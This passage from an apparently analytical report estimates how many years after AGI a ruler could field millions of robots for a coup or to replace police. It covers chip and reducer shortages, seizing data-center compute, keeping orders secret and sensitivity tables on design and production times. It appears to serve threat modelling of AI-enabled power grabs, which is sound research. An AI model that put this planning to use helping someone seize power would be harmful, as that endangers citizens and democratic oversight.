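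Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022, much faster growth than the engineer's 14 percent. Both figures can be right because AI has taken a growing share of advanced chip production and each new chip design does more calculations. Once AI uses most of that production, growth in AI computing will depend much more on new plants and better designs.

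The timing of the first orders therefore matters. A chip plant ordered on the day AGI arrived would take three to six years to build and tune. The base-case lag is 8.9 years, including three years of robot design, so the new plant's chips would be ready for most of the robots. If the ruler ordered the plant only after the robot design was finished, it might reach full production just as the build-up ended.

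### Chip supply in 2026

Demand from AI companies has been an early test of how fast the industry responds to a surge. In an interview quoted by the investment platform Longport, Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that AI expansion was limited a few years ago by advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, then by electricity and then by data centers. He thinks the main limit is now chipmaking again.

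Patel expects ASML's machines to become the final limit by 2030. *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) summarises his estimate that they could cap new AI computing at about 200 gigawatts a year. At Binder's 12 kilowatts per server, 200 gigawatts would power about 130 million H100s, enough for 270 million robots a year at 1 PFLOP/s each, or 2.7 million at 100 PFLOP/s each. More efficient chips would raise both robot totals, but if each robot needs 100 PFLOP/s, the world's entire chip output in 2030 might not be enough for the base case.

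Buyers are already competing for the existing supply. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* describes backlogs of several years at ASML. In a survey by IBM and the chip industry association SEMI, 83 percent of companies that buy AI chips said they had already experienced supply problems. Memory is scarce too, and Patel says its cost has raised phone and computer prices so much that some consumers have stopped buying.

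Some of the increase in chip spending has gone to higher prices instead of more chips. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* calls price inflation the main driver of growth in the chip market, which is expanding by only 11 percent in constant dollars. This supports the critic's view of the first years but does not refute Binder, since many of the plants companies have ordered are not yet open. SEMI (2025) expected 105 new chip plants to start up by 2028, 84 of which were already in progress, and thought the industry would need at least 30 more by 2030.

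### China's shortage of chips

China makes nearly all the humanoids and most of the magnets, but it has few AI chips. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures in the newsletter *Weekly*. If each robot needed 1 PFLOP/s and nothing else used the chips, they could run 2.3 million robots. The number of chips had grown almost fivefold in two years. At that rate, China would have enough for ten million robots by late 2027, again if robots used every chip.

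American export controls are one reason for the shortage. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. NVIDIA designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. In Epoch AI's sales data, one H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, while Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as 0.77. But Huawei shipped only 132,000 H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. A year of shipments at that rate would be enough for about a million robots.

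Controls on equipment may matter more in the long run, because they limit how many chips China can make. Chinese plants cannot buy EUV machines, but they can print fine patterns with older machines by repeating the printing and etching steps. This requires more etching equipment, which Deloitte expects to become a new target for restrictions. *The Semiconductor Supercycle* cites a report that Chinese laboratories have reverse-engineered parts of an EUV machine, though that is still far from making dozens of machines a year.

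A Chinese ruler could probably avoid the worst of the shortage by using robots that need little computing. China's chips at the end of 2025 could run 23 million robots that each needed 0.1 PFLOP/s. An American ruler would have plenty of computing but few robots to control. The United States would lose much of its supply of new chips in a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the best ones, but it could keep using the chips it already had.

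### Robots against data centers

Robots and data centers compete for the same parts even when the robots carry their own computers. Chips for both come from advanced plants, and Dwarkesh Podcast reports that NVIDIA's early orders have secured most of the capacity for the newest processors and for the fast memory that data centers use. On-board computers can use ordinary memory, but one such computer, the Jetson Thor, has 128 gigabytes, as much as ten or more phones.

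Private robot owners could outbid many data-center customers if robots needed little computing. Binder assumes renting an H100 costs $2.50 an hour. A robot that needs 1 PFLOP/s would use half a chip, costing $1.25 an hour, to do work he values at $30 an hour. At 24 PFLOP/s, the chips alone would cost $30 an hour, as much as the human worker. Companies would then keep employing people, and ordinary demand would not produce the large robot industry that a ruler could later take over.

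A government might pay more than any company would, because it values robots that cannot refuse orders. Even if each robot needed 100 PFLOP/s, a coup with 5,000 robots would take 250,000 chips, less than 2 percent of those running at the end of 2025. But renting enough chips for ten million robots would cost about $11 trillion a year, more than a third of American output.

Taking over existing chips would be quicker than building new plants. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so an American government would need to pressure only a few companies. Their data centers could switch to controlling robots as soon as the software was ready, whereas a car factory takes months to convert. The ruler would lose the work those chips had been doing, including any AI research and engineering that the build-up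 relied on. A force controlled from data centers would still depend on the people who run them, any of whom could switch it off.

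## Varying the assumptions one at a time and together

The base case assumes three years of design, a nine-month start-up delay, a starting capacity of 200,000 robots a year and output that doubles every year. With those inputs, a force of ten million robots exists 8.9 years after AGI. The table below changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their base values. Lags and growth times here are this report's own calculations unless a source is named, and differences are calculated before rounding.

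The shortest design time follows Binder's optimistic view of existing hardware, and the longest assumes that the design needs a new idea. An eight-month doubling time fits the wartime record, and a two-year doubling time fits the growth of solar panels and smartphones. The starting capacities match market forecasts for an expansion that begins between 2027 and 2030.

| Assumption | Base value | Fast value | Slow value | Lag, fast (years) | Lag, slow (years) | Difference (years) |
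|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design time, W | 3 years | 1 year | 10 years | 6.9 | 15.9 | 9.0 |
| Target fleet, N | 10 million | 1 million | 100 million | 5.9 | 12.2 | 6.3 |
| Production doubling time, d | 1 year | 8 months | 2 years | 7.6 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Starting capacity, P | 200,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| Start-up delay, S | 9 months | 6 months | 2 years | 8.7 | 10.2 | 1.5 |

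Design time ranks first mainly because its slow value is ten times its fast one, while the slow doubling time is only three times the fast one. If every input changes by the same proportion, the two have about the same effect. Doubling the design time adds 3.0 years to the lag, and doubling the doubling time adds 3.2. Doubling the target or halving the starting capacity adds about one year, and doubling the start-up delay adds nine months.

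Most of the target's range comes from the choice of country. For the United States alone, a target of 1.8 to 36 million gives a lag of 6.6 to 10.7 years.

With a wider range for the doubling time, from six months to three years, the growth time runs from 3.1 to 10.9 years, and the doubling time matters more than the target. Raising the starting capacity from 16,000 a year, which was humanoid output in 2025, to two million a year cuts the growth time from 8.8 years to 2.2. Varying the design time from zero to ten years moves the date by ten years. Only the start-up delay stays unimportant across any reasonable range.

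### The threshold effect of a supply ceiling

A shortage of parts puts a ceiling on annual output. It delays the date only if output reaches that ceiling, but it can then matter more than everything else. In the base case, output is 7.1 million robots a year when the fleet reaches ten million, so any ceiling above that has no effect. The next table shows growth times under the ceilings that particular shortages would impose, assuming each ceiling stays fixed for the whole build-up.

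| Ceiling (robots a year) | What would cause it | Years to 10 million | Years to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | Robots need 10 PFLOP/s each and get a tenth of 2025's AI chip output | 38.5 | 385 |
| 500,000 | Reducer output stays at today's level | 20.5 | 200 |
| 770,000 | An American ruler gets a tenth of the new American magnet output expected in 2035 | 13.9 | 131 |
| 1.5 million | Reducer output triples | 8.3 | 68 |
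| 2.6 million | Robots need 1 PFLOP/s each and get a tenth of 2025's AI chip output | 6.2 | 41 |
| 5 million | Reducer output grows tenfold | 5.3 | 23 |
| 15 million | Reducer output grows thirtyfold | 5.2 | 11 |
| None | Every part is plentiful | 5.2 | 8.4 |

Raising the ceiling on annual output from 500,000 robots to 1.5 million saves twelve years in building a fleet of ten million, while raising it from five million to 15 million saves about five weeks. A fleet of 100 million is much more exposed to shortages, because annual output in the base case would have to reach 69.5 million before the fleet was complete.

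The longest times in the table are too pessimistic as forecasts, because suppliers would expand. Suppose the reducer ceiling starts at 500,000 robots a year and doubles every two years, which is close to what Denain and Rivière treat as a floor on current expansion plans. Robot output reaches the ceiling after 2.6 years and then grows only as fast as the supply of reducers. The fleet still reaches ten million in 6.1 years, about a year later than with unlimited parts. How fast the supply of the scarcest part grows matters much more than how many suppliers make today.

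A ceiling also makes the other assumptions about production matter less, because assembly plants built faster than suppliers can expand will mostly sit idle. Without a ceiling, a ruler reaches ten million robots 4.6 years sooner with an eight-month doubling time than with a two-year one. With a fixed ceiling of 1.5 million robots a year, the advantage shrinks to 2.2 years, and with a ceiling of 500,000 it shrinks to seven months.

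### Combining fast and slow assumptions

Changing all the assumptions together, to either their fast or their slow values in the first table, gives a much wider range of dates than changing any one alone. In these cases, the target is ten million robots and no part runs short.

| Case | W | S | P | d | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input fast | 1 year | 6 months | 500,000 | 8 months | 4.5 years |
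| Base case | 3 years | 9 months | 200,000 | 1 year | 8.9 years |
| Every input slow | 10 years | 2 years | 100,000 | 2 years | 22.3 years |
| No design time and very fast growth | 0 | 6 months | 200,000 | 6 months | 3.6 years |
| Long design time and very slow growth | 10 years | 2 years | 200,000 | 3 years | 22.9 years |

A range of 4.5 to 22.3 years is too wide if the inputs are independent. If each of the four has a 25 percent chance of taking its fast value, 50 percent its base value and 25 percent its slow value, the chance that all four are fast is 1 in 256, the same as the chance that all four are slow. Most combinations mix fast and slow values that partly cancel. The result has about an 80 percent chance of falling between 6.7 and 16.6 years, and the median is 9.6 years. The median is later than the base case because the slow values lie further from the base values than the fast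 ones do.

These odds are illustrative, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, because one cause could change several inputs at once. An AI much better than human engineers would design the robot sooner, plan the first factories better and remove faults from production lines faster. If the robots broke down often, design would take longer and the robots would be less useful for building more robots, so output would double more slowly.

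If a common cause set all four inputs, the fast and slow extremes would each have a one-in-four chance. If there is an even chance that a common cause sets all four and an even chance that they vary independently, the chance that every input is fast is about 13 percent, compared with 0.4 percent under full independence. The range that covers 80 percent of the probability widens back to 4.5 to 22.3 years. Allowing only three values for each input exaggerates the effect, but an analyst who multiplies separate probabilities will still be overconfident.

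Some links between the assumptions narrow the range instead. The slowest case assumes that output is still only 100,000 robots a year after ten years of design work, which would require the whole humanoid industry to stall. If output were 200,000 in the third year and doubled every two years after that, it would reach 2.3 million by the tenth. The lag would then be 14.7 years instead of 22.3, even with the other slow values unchanged.

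War could bring the date forward or push it back. It would let a government take over car factories and pay any price for parts, which would shorten the start-up delay and the doubling time. But it would also destroy robots, so the ruler would have to build more of them, and it could cut off imported magnets and reducers.

### When a design delay costs little

Growth in starting capacity while the robot is being designed can nearly cancel a long delay. Suppose a ruler who could have begun expanding today from 200,000 robots a year must instead wait three years for engineers to finish the design. How much later the army arrives depends on how much robot makers expand their capacity during those three years.

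| Output during the three years | Starting capacity afterwards | Growth time to 10 million | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not grow | 200,000 | 5.2 years | 3.0 years |
| Doubles every two years | 566,000 | 3.7 years | 1.6 years |
| Doubles every 16 months | 951,000 | 3.1 years | 11 months |
| Doubles every year | 1.6 million | 2.4 years | 3 months |

If output doubles every year during a three-year delay in the design, the starting capacity is eight times larger when the design is ready, and the growth time falls by 2.7 years. The army is still three months late because the ruler has to replace the two million robots that factories made to the old design. If engineers could upgrade those robots with new hands and software, the design delay would not make the army late.

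Makers will build factories before the design of a police robot is finished if simpler robots already sell. Denain and Rivière think the first large markets are likely to be logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing, none of which needs fully dexterous hands. A factory that makes warehouse robots by the hundred thousand already has the workers, test equipment and motor suppliers that a police robot would need. Investors might also fund factories before the design is finished. Binder expects a great deal of capital to go into robot making once AGI arrives, because an automated factory would cost little more than an ordinary one and need no workers.

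Rivalry between states is another reason to start early. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. A government that feared falling behind could order factories before it knew exactly what they would make, accepting that some might need refitting.

Without such a buyer, makers have good reasons to wait. The laboratories and shows that buy most humanoids today could not absorb output that doubled every year for long. Growth in robotics can also stall. According to Denain and Rivière, robotic arm output went through a long plateau before the expansion of Chinese manufacturing revived it in the 2010s. Uncertainty about the design also deters makers, since a factory tooled for simple grippers would be poorly equipped to make hands with 50 small actuators each.

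The need for secrecy also discourages building ahead. A ruler planning to replace the police would have trouble explaining orders for millions of machines that nobody could yet use, whereas a company can openly prepare to make a million warehouse robots. The ruler would do better to let the civilian industry grow and take it over when the design was ready.

Some growth during the design period is more likely than none, though yearly doubling for several years would require strong civilian demand. The first table keeps starting capacity fixed, so it exaggerates the effect of design time. If output doubles every two years during the design period, a ten-year design time delays the army by 4.9 years compared with a one-year design time, instead of 9.0. That is about the same as the effect of the doubling time.

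### How Binder's results vary

In his model of the transition to an automated economy, Binder varied how much of its output the economy reinvests and how long new equipment takes to start working. The next table gives some of his results for the first doubling of electricity and other utilities, with all plants running day and night.

| Largest share of output reinvested | No delay | Average delay of six months | Average delay of one year |
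|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 70% | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Delays matter more than reinvestment over these ranges. Cutting reinvestment from full to half adds about two months, because an economy short of machine makers and steelworks cannot usefully invest much more than half. Without delays, electricity would double in under six years even if people consumed 80 percent of output. At half reinvestment and a six-month delay, which is near the middle of what Binder considers plausible, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years.

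A one-year delay adds roughly three years to the first doubling of electricity, because it applies to every round of new equipment, not only to the first factories. An analyst who uses the lag formula to model a world where all construction is slow therefore has to lengthen both the doubling time and the start-up delay.

Binder names two simplifications that could shift all these times. Investors may need time to redirect their money, and builders may need time to learn automated construction, which would slow the transition. But the economy will probably have moved some way towards automation and machine building before AGI arrives, which would speed it up.

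Binder's results for an economy that has already completed the transition show how much growth depends on working hours. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates for plants that keep today's hours, run day and night with realistic stops, or never stop. The next table converts those rates into the time needed to reach ten million robots, starting from 200,000 a year. It includes his allowances for mining costs and delays.

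| Hours that plants run | All output reinvested | People consume part of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Today's hours | 7.0 years | 11.0 years |
| Day and night, with realistic stops | 5.8 years | 8.9 years |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 4.1 years | 5.9 years |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows. Robots can change tools and repair machines faster than people working in shifts, but furnaces still have to cool and cutting tools still wear out. The growth times are rough because they use the growth rate of a mature automated economy from the first day, when people would still be doing most of the work.

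Reinvestment matters much more here than in the transition, because in a mature economy every dollar that people consume could have gone into new machines. Much of consumption in the first years could not have been redirected that way. In this table, consumption adds about two to four years to the build-up, depending on working hours.

The price of robots and computing also affects the growth rate more than Binder suggests in his essay for AI Frontiers, where he writes that even a tenfold rise would not change the rate significantly. In his technical series, the same rise cuts the rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, although that case also assumes that each worker's replacement needs ten times as much computing. At those rates, the growth time for ten million robots increases from 4.7 years to 6.9.

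### Epoch's range for 2030

Denain and Rivière express their uncertainty as a range of output at a fixed date, three years after a jump in demand at the end of 2027. Their range for humanoids, from 1.5 million to more than 15 million a year, is tenfold, but it corresponds to a much narrower range of dates.

The next table assumes that output stays at 200,000 a year for nine months while the first factories are being built, then grows at a steady rate to the level shown. After 2030, output either keeps growing at that rate or stays flat.

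| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | Ten million built by, if growth continues | Ten million built by, if output stays level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | January 2033 | September 2036 |
| 3 million | March 2032 | July 2033 |
| 5 million | September 2031 | April 2032 |
| 10 million | April 2031 | June 2031 |
| 15 million | February 2031 | February 2031 |

The fastest and slowest cases are less than two years apart if growth continues, but five and a half years apart if output levels off after 2030. Nearly all of the added delay is in the slowest cases. Someone who thinks 1.5 million a year is the most likely outcome therefore needs to know what stopped output from going higher. Growth should continue if the limit was the time it took to build factories, but it might not if the limit was a lasting shortage of reducers.

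These dates leave out design time, but a ruler with AGI might beat them once the robot was ready.

Limits on parts and factories change the estimates for other robots by different amounts. Wartime growth rates alone would give 15 to 60 million quadrupeds a year by the end of 2030, but Denain and Rivière's central estimate after allowing for those limits is 8 to 15 million. They think 20 million is close to the most that reducer suppliers could support. For drones, they call 300 to 500 million a year ambitious but physically plausible, and a billion hard to reach because of propeller supply. That uncertainty hardly affects the date of a ten-million-drone force, since factories making 100 million a year would build it in five weeks.

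### Which assumptions matter most

The ranking depends heavily on the size of the target. The next table shows how many years each input moves the date, using the ranges from the first table. The last two rows compare a fixed supply ceiling with unlimited parts.

| Assumption | 1 million robots | 10 million robots | 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design time, 1 to 10 years | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
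| Doubling time, 8 months to 2 years | 1.1 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| Starting capacity, 100,000 to 500,000 a year | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Start-up delay, 6 months to 2 years | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ceiling of 5 million a year | 0 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
| Ceiling of 500,000 a year | 0.3 | 15.3 | 192 |

For one million robots, design time matters most of the four main inputs. Doubling time matters least, because output has to double only a couple of times. For ten million, the inputs rank from most to least important as design time, doubling time, starting capacity and start-up delay, provided that parts suppliers can expand. For a hundred million, doubling time matters as much as design time, and a ceiling that would barely delay the smaller forces could delay the largest by 15 years.

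Design time has the largest effect on the date of ten million robots only under some assumptions. If engineers were certain to finish within five years, the range due to design time would shrink to 4.0 years, less than the range due to doubling time. Allowing for output growth during the design period makes the two ranges almost equal, as explained above. Design time therefore matters most if Brooks is right that robot hands need a breakthrough, while doubling time matters more if existing hardware is nearly good enough.

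The ranking also depends on who is building the army. Starting capacity is fairly certain for a Chinese ruler. For an American ruler, uncertainty about Tesla's Fremont line alone shifts the date by more than six years, so starting capacity ranks second, ahead of the doubling time. The supply ceiling could rank first for an American ruler without access to Chinese magnets, or for a Chinese ruler whose robots needed a lot of computing.

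Changing the type of robot can reverse the order. The next table uses projected output at the end of 2027 for humanoids and quadrupeds, and 2025 output for drones.

| Type of robot | Starting capacity | Effect of the doubling time on 10 million robots | Effect of raising the target from 1 million to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 200,000 | 4.6 years | 6.3 years |
| Quadrupeds | 500,000 | 3.0 years | 5.9 years |
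| Drones | 16 million | 1 month | 2.4 years |

Drone factories already make so many machines that the doubling time barely affects when a force of ten million could be ready. If developers needed even six more months to make drones select targets and coordinate without operators, the date would change more than it would from any likely error about production. The number of drones a ruler needs also matters more than how fast output grows, especially if each drone destroys itself in use.

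Quadrupeds fall between the two. If today's supply of planetary reducers permanently capped quadruped production at 750,000 a year, building ten million would take 13.4 years instead of 3.9. Denain and Rivière's central estimate for 2030 is more than ten times the cap, so the supply of reducers would matter for quadrupeds only if suppliers failed to respond to demand.
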